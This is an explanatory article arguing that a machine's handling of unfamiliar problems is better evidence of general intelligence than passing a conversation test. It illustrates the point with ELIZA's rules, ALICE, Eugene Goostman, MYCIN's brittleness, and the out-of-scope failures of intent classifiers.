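# General problem-solving as a criterion for machine intelligence, and the brittleness of narrow chatbots

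## Two ways to judge a machine: by its conversation and by how it handles unfamiliar problems

Machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do things that would count as thinking if a person did them. Researchers have argued since the first electronic computers about how to tell whether a machine has it. In the best-known test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and which is now named after him, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person. If the questioner cannot tell which is which, the machine has given good evidence of intelligence. Another test is how a machine handles problems that neither it nor its makers prepared for. By that standard, a small child working out how to open an unfamiliar toy gives better evidence of general intelligence than a program that succeeds in the one conversation its programmers planned.

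The two ways of judging usually agree when applied to people. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability that would also have helped with other skills. Chollet argues that this inference is not safe for a machine, which can become strong at chess by a method that does not help it do anything else.

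### The imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but drops it within a paragraph. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, suspects that Turing had a further motive. Until about 1950 "a machine that thinks" was close to a contradiction in terms, so a survey of usage would have returned a "no" regardless of what machines could do.

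Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. An interrogator sits in a room apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and questions both to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Everyone types, so the interrogator can't judge by voice. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often when a machine takes the man's part.

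Later in the paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and in a 1952 radio discussion he spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. Both count against some readers' conclusion that the machine must impersonate a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, reads the man-and-woman round as part of the scoring. It shows how often interrogators go wrong when one person impersonates another, and the machine does well if it produces errors at about that rate. In the version most people know today, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, one judge has to tell one person from one machine. Rapaport prefers not to speak of "the" Turing test, since some of the trials that go by the name follow Turing's rules and others do not.

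In Turing's imitation game, the judge may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write, and a chess problem, which the witness solves. The witness is also asked to add 34957 and 70764, and after half a minute answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. The machine is allowed to make human mistakes and to deny being a machine.

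The judge in Turing's game may not demand a practical demonstration, so a witness can boast of strength or good looks without having to prove either. Turing wanted this rule because typed answers separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. The rule also limits the judge's evidence about the machine to what it types.

Turing was content to use chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. They thought chess unimpressive because it runs on rules, and they asked for mastery of human language instead. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces Turing's switch to conversation to these objections. Turing also wanted judges who were not experts on machines. According to Gonçalves, this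 was because people who can explain a machine's behaviour feel little temptation to see intelligence in it, and because a verdict from ordinary people would show a change in how the public regards machines.

### The criterion and the forecast

Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking rather than a definition of it. He granted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the machine would lose. A man pretending to be a machine would also lose, because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. In Copeland's reading, success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive, though some living people cannot do it.

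The same paper contains a prediction that many later writers have confused with the test. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so three wrong verdicts in ten would be a fairly modest success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the length of the conversation, the number of exchanges and the rate of correct verdicts as adjustable settings rather than parts of the test, so whether the forecast came true doesn't settle whether the test is a good one. Turing expected much slower progress on a harder version. Diane Proudfoot recounts in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum) that in the 1952 discussion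 he gave "at least 100 years" before a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred.

The encyclopedia distinguishes two claims that most discussions of the Turing test run together, that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence and that a suitably programmed computer could pass it. Experiments can settle whether computers pass, and for short conversations they have. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes trials in which judges took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 73 per cent of the time. Counting deceived judges cannot settle the first claim, because people disagree about whether deceiving judges is good evidence of intelligence.

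### Narrow and general competence

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, makes the common complaint that the imitation game tests only whether people think a computer behaves like a human being, and does not directly test whether it behaves intelligently. Partly for this reason, researchers devised further tests, such as game playing. But a machine that plays one game superbly may be able to do nothing else, which raises the question of how broad its abilities are.

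A program that books flights by dialogue asks where the traveller wants to go, on what date and with how many others. It recognises the answers in a fair variety of phrasings, confirms the price and issues the ticket. It may do all this faster and more accurately than a human agent. A four-year-old handed a box with an unfamiliar kind of latch pushes the latch, tries to lift it, and perhaps twists it because a jar at home opens that way. She looks at what moved and tries again. She may never get the box open, but she can draw on her experience with other objects for things to try.

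The program should be compared with a human agent only on travel problems, since it would be unfair to judge it on tasks that require hands. For example, a customer might write that she will fly anywhere warm, provided her sister can get there on the same day from another city. A good human agent who has never had this request can work out what would satisfy it. If the programmers did not foresee the request, the program cannot do this and will most likely ask again for a destination.

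The flight program is a narrow system, competent only at the tasks its makers built or trained it for. The child's competence is general, if modest. Writers on AI often use "general" for the number of things a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI general-purpose when it can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term the same way but also includes systems that people can adapt to many tasks. It classes self-driving cars as narrow, even though driving in traffic takes skill. Chollet also requires that some of the tasks be new to both the system and its developers, since a machine might do a thousand jobs only because people had prepared it for each one. For judging intelligence, generality is the breadth of tasks and situations in which a system performs competently, including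 situations nobody prepared it for.

Chollet mentions a test of roughly this kind, which he credits to Wozniak. The machine must enter a randomly chosen kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This is a practical demonstration, which the judge in Turing's test is not allowed to request.

Turing wanted a machine that could learn, and he used conversation to examine it. Among the reasons people give for doubting that machines could think, he listed their experience that each machine serves a very limited purpose and becomes useless for a slightly different one. He attributed much of this to small storage capacity. To produce a good player of the imitation game, he planned to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, which he expected to be easier than writing out an adult's mind by hand. On Gonçalves's reading, a machine that engineers had designed specially to pass would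 not qualify. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's lessons so that it grew automatically into an intended form would be cheating, hardly better than hiding a man inside it.

### Programs that converse, and ways of measuring them

People now talk to two very different kinds of programs. A scripted chatbot matches the user's words against patterns its author wrote in advance and returns a reply linked to the matching pattern. A famous early example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and to reason.

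A language model learns from text called its training data, and Rapaport reserves the term "large language model" for models with very large amounts of it. Training data makes it harder to judge how a model handles unfamiliar problems, because a question that seems new to the judge may have appeared in the data many times. The author of a scripted chatbot can read the script to see what it covers, but nobody has read all of a language model's training data.

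A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because they take few resources to run and test every system the same way. He also observes that people who optimise for a single score tend to take shortcuts on everything the score doesn't measure.

Transfer is using something learned in one situation to solve a problem in another. It is called near transfer when the situations are similar and far transfer when they are very different. A four-year-old who twists a latch because jar lids twist is transferring what she knows. A system that lacks transfer is liable to be brittle, meaning that it fails abruptly just outside the range its makers prepared it for, often with no sign that anything has changed.

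### The argument for unfamiliar problems

The case for judging machines by how they handle unfamiliar problems, in preference to how they converse, has four premises:

1. A machine can succeed in a dialogue through competence that extends no further than that dialogue.
2. General intelligence is competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations.
3. Young children show such carry-over.
4. Researchers can measure carry-over, in machines as well as in children.

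The conclusion is that coping with unfamiliar problems is a better marker of general intelligence than success in a prepared conversation.

These premises are claims of different kinds. Premise 1 is about what is possible, and a single clear case is enough to establish it for some dialogues. That case may not extend to others, because a competence that is enough for booking a flight may be useless in an hour of hostile questions on any subject. Premise 2 proposes a meaning for "general intelligence", so no experiment could refute it, though someone who thinks intelligence is a large stock of skills, however acquired, would reject it. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about children, and evidence that they solve new problems only when these closely resemble ones they have practised would count against it.

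Premise 3 also matters because a child who cannot yet read could not play a typed game, yet hardly anyone doubts that she has the beginnings of general intelligence. If she shows carry-over, then testing for carry-over identifies at least one clear case that Turing's game misses.

A test of how well people or machines transfer what they have learned must use problems they haven't seen before. This is hard to guarantee for a machine trained on more text than any person could read. The test must also account for the knowledge and experience a test-taker starts with, such as a child's years of handling objects or a program's built-in knowledge.

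The conclusion only compares two kinds of evidence, so a person can accept it and still think that a long, searching conversation is good evidence of intelligence. It also does not favour children over machines. If a machine opened unfamiliar latches, or did the equivalent in its own medium, as readily as a four-year-old does, the same verdict would apply to both.

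## How scripted chatbots work and what happens when the script runs out

The first premise requires a clear example of a machine that can keep up a dialogue and do nothing else. ELIZA is a good one because its rules are simple enough to follow by hand. Joseph Weizenbaum developed the program at MIT between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the method and gives a complete set of rules.

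The program takes all its conversation from a separate file, the script, which lists the words to look for and the replies that go with them. Replacing the script produces a different conversation from the same program, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist.

### How ELIZA turns a sentence into a reply

ELIZA scans a typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script. It swaps "I" for "you", "my" for "your" and "you" for "I", among others, so that the reply can refer to the person typing. Some words are keywords, which have reply rules and may have a rank. In the DOCTOR script, "computer" has rank 50 and "my" has rank 2, while "I" has no rank, which counts as zero. ELIZA uses the keyword with the highest rank, or the earliest one if several tie.

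Weizenbaum illustrates keyword ranks with the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me". If all keywords counted equally, ELIZA would respond to "I" because it comes first, and might merely repeat the sentence. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who complain about everybody usually have a particular person in mind, and ELIZA can then ask who.

When ELIZA reaches a comma or full stop, it discards the text that follows if it has already found a keyword, and the text before if it hasn't. It therefore never transforms more than one phrase or sentence at a time.

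Each keyword has templates, which are stored patterns with gaps. Weizenbaum called the templates that split a sentence into parts decomposition rules and the ones that build a reply reassembly rules. In a decomposition rule, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. In a reassembly rule, a number such as 3 marks where the third part of the sentence goes.

Weizenbaum's own worked example is "It seems that you hate me". Under the printed DOCTOR script, ELIZA handles it like this:

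1. It swaps "you" for "I" and "me" for "you" and gets "It seems that I hate you".
2. It finds one keyword with rules, "you". The script lists "me" only as a word to swap, and doesn't list the others at all.
3. It tries the first decomposition rule for "you", which requires "I remind you of", and then the second, which requires "I are" (the swapped form of "you are"). Neither fits.
4. It tries the third, `0 I 0 YOU`, which fits and divides the sentence into "It seems that", "I", "hate" and "you".
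5. It takes the first reassembly rule on that list, `WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU`, puts the third part in the gap and prints "Why do you think I hate you".

If the user types the same sentence again, ELIZA moves to the next reassembly rule and prints "You like to think I hate you - don't you". The third time, it prints "What makes you think I hate you", the reply Weizenbaum gives when he explains the method. After the last rule on the list, it returns to the first, so a user has to retype the sentence several times to notice the repetition.

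These steps don't depend on the word "hate", so "It seems that you refrigerate me" would produce "Why do you think I refrigerate you" in the same way. If the user leaves off the final "me", the third rule no longer fits. ELIZA then falls back on the last rule for "you", which accepts any sentence containing that word, and prints "We were discussing you - not me".

### A sum and a request for a plan

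Turing's sample interrogator asked for a sum. If a user asks ELIZA for one by typing "Add seven to five", the program finds no keyword and prints a stock reply from a list that every script must contain under the heading NONE. In the DOCTOR script, the first of these replies is "I am not sure I understand you fully", and the others are "Please go on", "What does that suggest to you" and "Do you feel strongly about discussing such things". If the user types "What is seven plus five" instead, ELIZA finds the keyword "what" and prints "Why do you ask".

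When ELIZA finds no keyword, it sometimes reuses an earlier statement by the user instead of printing a stock reply. To do this, it stores a reworded copy of each sentence in which "my" is the top-ranked keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions a boyfriend near the start and much later types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA responds with a question about whether this has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". It would have produced the same question if the user had typed "Add seven to five" at that point, even though the question reads like a therapist's insight.

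A request for a plan does contain keywords, but ELIZA's replies never include a plan. Suppose a user types "Can you plan a trip to Paris". The keywords "can" and "you" have the same rank, so ELIZA uses the rules for "can", which comes first. It prints "You believe I can plan a trip to Paris don't you". If the user repeats the request, ELIZA prints "Why do you ask", then "You want me to be able to plan a trip to Paris", then "Perhaps you would like to be able to plan a trip to Paris yourself". On the fifth attempt, it returns to the first reply.

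With a different script, ELIZA could do the sum. Hay, in *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, reports helping to show that the 1966 program is Turing complete, which means that with the right script it could carry out any computation a computer can. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) mentions the same result. But somebody would have to think of addition beforehand and write a script for it, and that script would be no better prepared for the next request nobody had thought of.

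Weizenbaum blamed the program as well as the script, because ELIZA discards nearly everything the user types. He thought the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not the ability to keep a conversation going. In his example, a man mentions that he is not married and later speaks of his wife. A better program would infer that he was widowed or divorced, or perhaps just confused.

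### Why Weizenbaum chose a therapist

In most conversations, ELIZA's ignorance would quickly show. A travel agent, for example, has to have heard of Paris. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says that he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

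The choice of role also shaped what users said. Weizenbaum found that ELIZA performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. People who follow that instruction talk about their feelings and families, which the script covers, and are unlikely to ask it to do arithmetic.

### The original code and its revival

For about fifty years hardly anyone saw Weizenbaum's original ELIZA program. Home-computer users knew a BASIC version that a magazine printed in 1977. Computer scientists knew Bernie Cosell's copy in the programming language Lisp, so many people believed the original was in Lisp too. Weizenbaum had actually used MAD-SLIP, a combination of tools that soon went out of use. In *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, Shrager (2021) describes searching Weizenbaum's papers at MIT with the archivist Myles Crowley. The first folder they opened, from files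 labelled "Computer Conversations", held a full listing of the code with a DOCTOR script attached.

Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got ELIZA's recovered code running on software that imitates the IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum used. They had to copy out most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand because text-recognition software could not handle the faded printout, and they rewrote several missing functions. ELIZA ran again on 21 December 2024. Given the published script, it reproduced the conversation in Weizenbaum's paper except at two points, where the recovered code, a slightly earlier version, lacks features that the paper describes.

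Running the program also exposed a fault that would have been very hard to find by reading the code. This version crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", so the addition problem in Turing's sample dialogue would probably have crashed it.

The recovered code includes a teaching mode, which Weizenbaum mentioned only in passing, that lets the user add rules during a conversation. Lane and colleagues added a rule that answered "hi" and any words after it with "goodbye" and the same words. When they typed "hi to all my friends", ELIZA printed "Your friends", because "my" outranked "hi". They raised the rank of "hi" to 9 and got "Goodbye to all your friends". The new rule had failed because of an old one unrelated to greetings, and a person had to notice and fix the problem.

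### ALICE: the same method with 41,000 patterns

Richard Wallace began work on the chatbot ALICE in 1995. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, he accepts that its basic design resembles ELIZA's. ALICE differs mostly in scale, with about 41,000 units of pattern and reply, which Wallace calls categories, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. More than 500 volunteers contributed to ALICE.

They wrote the categories in AIML, a markup language that Wallace designed. Each category pairs a pattern, which matches an input, with a template, AIML's term for the reply. A template can also send a reworded version of the input back to be matched again. If a user types "Hiya", for example, ALICE treats it as "Hello" and gives the same reply, so an author needn't write a separate answer for each phrasing. Another feature checks the bot's last remark, so that a "yes" can get a reply suited to the question before it.

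ALICE grew through a process Wallace called targeting. The program records inputs that don't fully match any category, and its operator writes replies to them, starting with the most common. This works because people say much the same things to a chatbot. Wallace told Slashdot that about 45,000 categories covered almost everything people had ever said to ALICE. In 2000 and 2001, ALICE won the Loebner Prize for the most human computer in an annual contest modelled on the Turing test, though no program in the contest had ever ranked above the human participants.

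A user chatting about ordinary things takes much longer to exhaust ALICE's 41,000 categories than ELIZA's 200, and sees fewer stock replies along the way. But ALICE's matching is no deeper than ELIZA's. Wallace (2001) stored facts as ready-made sentences. For example, the pattern `HOW MANY CENTIMETERS * INCH`, where the star stands for any words, triggers the reply that an inch is about 2.54 cm. This is right if the user asks about an inch, but "How many centimeters are in a square inch" also fits the pattern. Unless another category matches it first, ALICE will answer this question about area with a length.

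AIML patterns that capture a name can fail in a similar way. Game Developer describes one that answers "My name is Roger Rabbit" with "It's good to meet you, Roger Rabbit". If the user types "My name is Bob, because I was named after my father", the greeting uses everything after "My name is" as the name.

Targeting starts with the most frequent inputs, so the remaining gaps are in the rare ones, which a user with an unusual problem is likely to type. Any learning is done by the person who writes the new replies. Wallace knew of the alternative, a machine that could learn language as a child does, but pointed out that nobody had built one. He also expected people to deliberately teach such a machine falsehoods.

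Wallace's best defence of the method is that people do the same thing. He has no interest in sport, and as a teenager he got through conversations about it by answering "Did you see the game last night?" with "No, who won?" He argues that in most casual talk each reply depends only on the remark before it. This is plausible for small talk at parties, and it helps explain why a script can do well in a short chat. He allows that it may not hold in a courtroom or a classroom, where a speaker has to keep track of what others have said. Later commercial chatbots classify requests by purpose instead of matching words, which has its own limits.

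### Eugene Goostman

The most publicised program of this kind is Eugene Goostman, which plays a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy from Odessa. Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko began it in 2001. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that the program had won a contest at the Royal Society in London. In the announcement, Veselov explained the persona by saying that a boy of that age can claim to know anything, and nobody is surprised when he doesn't.

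Thirty judges each held five-minute typed conversations with a program and a person at the same time, then marked each as human, machine or unsure. The University of Reading, which organised the contest, reported that Goostman had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human and had therefore passed the Turing test. The pass mark of 30 per cent came from Turing's forecast for the year 2000.

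*Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) includes the ten conversations behind the 33 per cent. Six of the ten judges marked Goostman as human, and four marked it unsure. Warwick and Shah counted the unsure verdicts because Turing's forecast concerns judges who fail to make the right identification, which is a fair reading, but only 20 per cent of all the judges took the program for a person.

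The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, questioned a version of the program that was available online, possibly an older one. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Goostman said it couldn't "make a choice right now". Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It said a millipede has "just two, but Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five". For an ant, it repeated the camel answer word for word.

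Goostman's dodges fall into four kinds, and many replies combine two of them.

- **Change of subject.** After failing to choose between the shoebox and Everest, the program remarked that it had forgotten to ask where Aaronson was from. At the Royal Society, a question about the weather got "Let's get on with our conversation!"
- **Question in return.** Goostman repeatedly asked judges about their jobs and home towns. Warwick and Shah think this tactic worked well, because judges who answered were no longer asking questions. In the conversations that judges controlled throughout, the program often did less well.
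- **Joke.** One judge asked Goostman to talk about itself and learned that it was a son of Rockefeller and had arrived by limousine. A reader of Aaronson's blog asked for the square root of minus one, and the program passed the question to its guinea pig.
- **Excuse of age or language.** Another reader asked how to add two fractions, and the program replied that it was only 13 and still at school. At the Royal Society it also asked a judge to rephrase a simple question because it was "bewildered". Its faulty English made such replies more believable.

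People use all of these dodges too, so a single one proves little. Aaronson's questions were effective because they were so easy. He pointed out that at 13 he knew how many legs a camel has. The language excuse also fails if the judge can test it. A third reader reported that Goostman could not understand "Where do you live?" in Ukrainian.

Some judges asked questions that needed no outside knowledge. Veselov told RFE/RL that these included "What color is the red car?" and "Paul is playing football. What is Paul doing?" Each question contains its own answer, so the program's persona as a boy could not excuse a wrong one. Veselov acknowledged the program's limits, saying that it could imitate a five-minute dialogue and calling it a literary and psychological creation. He had not updated it for the contest, because new patterns can overlap with old ones and make the whole program worse. It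 still named Leonid Kuchma, who had left office in 2005, as president of Ukraine.

### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a program with understanding or feelings because of its words, even when simple rules produce them. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some ELIZA users were very hard to convince that it was not human. Wallace retells Weizenbaum's later account of secretaries at MIT who spent hours confiding in the program. One was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the records of those conversations.

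Weizenbaum attributed the effect to the way people normally listen. They assume that the other party means something, and they supply the background knowledge and reasoning that would make sense of each reply. An odd reply can even improve their opinion of the speaker, since it may seem subtle. The effect lasts until their explanations for the replies become too strained or contradict each other.

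In one of the Royal Society transcripts, a judge opened with "greeting!" and Goostman answered "Calm down, please", very likely because of the exclamation mark. The judge apologised and explained that they had meant "greetings". When the judge mentioned working at a curry stall, again with an exclamation mark, the program asked the judge not to shout. At the end of the conversation, the judge was unsure whether Goostman was a machine.

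ELIZA's replies make the listener's work even easier. They often consist of the user's own words, which keeps them on the user's subject, and a question such as "Why do you think I hate you" contains no claim that could turn out false. A five-minute limit also helps because it leaves little time for contradictions to accumulate.

One explanation for Goostman's success is that the judges were inexperienced. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) argues that anyone slightly familiar with chatbots could unmask the program quickly. That is probably true of anyone who asks the right questions, but expertise alone wasn't enough. One of the six judges who marked Goostman as human was a robotics expert who knew about machine conversation. When that judge asked for the program's weight, it answered with a story about a grandfather's advice never to volunteer information.

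The judges also mistook humans for machines. One asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied that she had as many as right hands. The judge marked her as definitely a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. The same judge was unsure whether Goostman was a human or a machine, though it had opened the conversation by passing on its guinea pig's regards.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that no listener, human or machine, understands absolutely, and that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is enough. Someone who mainly wants to feel heard may get that from ELIZA. But for practical use, Weizenbaum thought, a program would have to reveal its misunderstandings instead of concealing them, because otherwise the user would not know what information to supply.

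## Brittleness: failure at the edge of a fixed set of requests

Hidden misunderstandings do more harm when people act on what a program tells them. In the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs meant to hold a specialist's knowledge and apply it to individual cases. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) described these systems as often very impressive in their own fields but "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations.

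### MYCIN and the cholera patient

McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advises doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asks about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, then recommends antibiotics. The doctor answers in single words or standard phrases, so the program never has to interpret free English. MYCIN's rules, like ELIZA's, pair a pattern with an action, but MYCIN matches the patterns against facts about the case rather than the wording of a sentence. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts on bacterial disease.

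If a doctor reports cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before that. MYCIN cannot take this into account because its rules cover bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. It also doesn't predict what a treatment will do, so a doctor can't ask it what would happen if she gave the patient penicillin.

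MYCIN responded differently to bacteria it had no record of. One was *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease and which scientists came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. A doctor who entered a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response", which didn't help with treatment but let the doctor know to look elsewhere. The cholera advice was more dangerous because it looked exactly like MYCIN's good advice.

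### Narrowness, ordinary error and gradual decline

Brittleness is abrupt failure just outside the range a system was prepared for. A narrow system, meaning one with a small range, need not be brittle if it can recognise a case it doesn't cover, as MYCIN did with new bacteria.

Ordinary errors occur on requests a system was built to handle. MYCIN must sometimes have recommended the wrong drug for a blood infection, and its makers could estimate how often by testing it on more blood infections. No number of these tests would have revealed the cholera problem. A high score on the intended task is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform just outside it.

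A system can also get worse gradually as conditions become harder. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) added noise to 120 spoken requests, transcribed them by machine and gave the transcripts to a simple program that sorts requests by purpose. The program sorted 92.5 per cent correctly with clean sound, 88.3 per cent with fairly heavy noise and 80 per cent when the noise was as strong as the speech. A person using such a system would notice the decline.

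The harm brittleness does depends partly on the user. McCarthy, answering questions after his lecture, said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. A doctor knows that cholera patients need fluids, but someone typing to a bank's chatbot usually doesn't know what its designers left out.

### How a task chatbot chooses an action

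Many customer-service chatbots are built around a list of actions that users may want, which developers call intents. Suppose a customer types "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking", a request from the dataset that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) present in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. A typical program handles it in four steps:

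1. A classifier, which is a program trained on example sentences, assigns the request to one intent on the list, in this case transferring money.
2. The program fills the slots, which are the details that the action requires. It finds an amount (100 dollars), a source (savings) and a destination (checking). If a detail is missing, it asks for it.
3. It sends the details to the bank's own software, which moves the money.
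4. It puts the result into a template, such as "I have moved [amount] to [destination]", and prints it.

The classifier is an advance on ALICE, whose volunteers had to write a pattern for each kind of wording. A classifier can learn an intent from about a hundred examples and then recognise phrasings that were not among them. But the list of intents stays the same until a developer adds to it and retrains the classifier.

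Many classifiers calculate a score for each intent, convert the scores to probabilities and choose the most probable intent. The usual formula is

`p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))`

where `z_i` is the score for intent `i`, `n` is the number of intents and `e` is about 2.718. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier divides all its confidence among the intents on the list.

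A bank chatbot might have only three intents: reporting a lost card, checking a balance and transferring money. A customer writes, "I have lost my father and need to close his account." Because of the word "lost", the classifier might give the lost-card intent a score of 2, the balance intent 1 and the transfer intent 0. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The classifier chooses the lost-card intent, and the chatbot asks the customer for the card number.

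The probabilities also don't show how badly a request fits. If the three scores were −8, −9 and −10, meaning that the request resembled none of the intents, the probabilities would still be 67, 24 and 9 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A classifier without a "none of these" option must therefore assign every new kind of request to a wrong intent, and it can do so with high confidence.

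Rodrigues and Vas showed this on a larger scale. They divided 150 intents into two sets of 75, as if for two different apps, and trained a classifier called RoBERTa on one set. It was right on 96.8 per cent of requests to its own app and 0 per cent of requests to the other. RoBERTa could only answer with intents from its own app, so it would have scored zero on the other app's requests however well it understood English.

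### A customer with two flight quotes

*Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017) studies the logs of two companies' customer-service chatbots. It includes an anonymised but representative conversation in which a customer has two quotes for a flight and asks for the details of each ticket. The chatbot tells the customer to select "Buy" next to the preferred ticket. The customer explains that they don't want to buy until they know the details, and the chatbot replies with an instruction for people renting a car.

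The customer asks whether they are talking to a real person, then complains about the random answer on car rental. The chatbot only then replies that it is "not trained on that yet". The customer asks for a human and learns that none is available online.

This chatbot could admit failure. Sandbank and colleagues explain that a program can give such a reply when the classifier's confidence is low. But the customer's two questions about tickets were close enough to supported topics to get ordinary replies, and the chatbot admitted failure only in response to the complaint. Rephrasing often doesn't help, because the classifier may assign the new wording to the same wrong intent, and the chatbot then repeats its answer.

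Sandbank and colleagues estimate that the worst conversations are typically under 10 per cent of the total, which can still affect many people. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, found in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and estimated that 37 per cent of the population had dealt with one in 2022. Much of the industry still relied on simple rules and preset replies. The CFPB judged chatbots useful for basic questions but less useful for more complex problems. Customers complained of wasted time, wrong information and extra fees.

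### 150 intents and everything else

An out-of-scope request is a reasonable request that matches none of the actions a chatbot supports. Few public datasets contained any before Larson and colleagues collected 23,700 short requests from paid online workers. Of these, 22,500 belong to 150 supported intents, or types of request, in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 are out of scope. Some of the out-of-scope requests are close to supported ones. For example, the imagined chatbot can text the user's mother but can't create a contact for her.

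Larson and colleagues measured how many supported requests each classifier assigned to the right intent, and how many out-of-scope requests it caught. They cared more about missed out-of-scope requests than about false alarms, because a miss gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only makes the user try again.

BERT, a neural network that learns from a large body of text by predicting missing words, was the most accurate classifier on supported requests, getting 96.9 per cent of them right. When Larson and colleagues trained it with 100 out-of-scope examples, it caught only 40.3 per cent of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests and mistook the rest, almost 600, for supported ones.

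They tried three ways of providing a "none of these" option:

- Add an extra class, so that "out of scope" becomes a 151st intent with its own training examples.
- Set a confidence threshold, and treat any request as out of scope if the most probable intent falls below it.
- Use a two-stage filter, which decides whether a request is in scope before a classifier chooses the intent.

| Remedy, with BERT | Supported requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
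|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two-stage filter, fewer supported examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two-stage filter, sentences from Wikipedia added | 96.0% | 40.4% |

Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, had the best result of any classifier on out-of-scope requests, at 66 per cent. It was trained with 250 out-of-scope examples and was right on only 90.9 per cent of supported requests.

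More out-of-scope examples clearly help, but they are hard to collect. Larson and colleagues wrote prompts to elicit out-of-scope requests, but only about 69 per cent of the results were out of scope, and someone who knew all 150 intents had to check each request. The range of possible requests is also unlimited, so any collection is a small and lopsided sample. Qian, Qi and colleagues, who worked on IBM's chatbot platform, warn in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) that a classifier with an extra class for out-of-scope requests can adapt too closely to the examples it has and miss other kinds.

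Confidence thresholds need no out-of-scope examples for training, but an in-scope request can also produce low confidence. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, a customer asks to speak to an agent about a retirement account. The chatbot supports both speaking to an agent and retirement accounts, so the classifier divides its confidence between them. The top probability may then fall below the threshold, and the chatbot rejects a request it could have handled.

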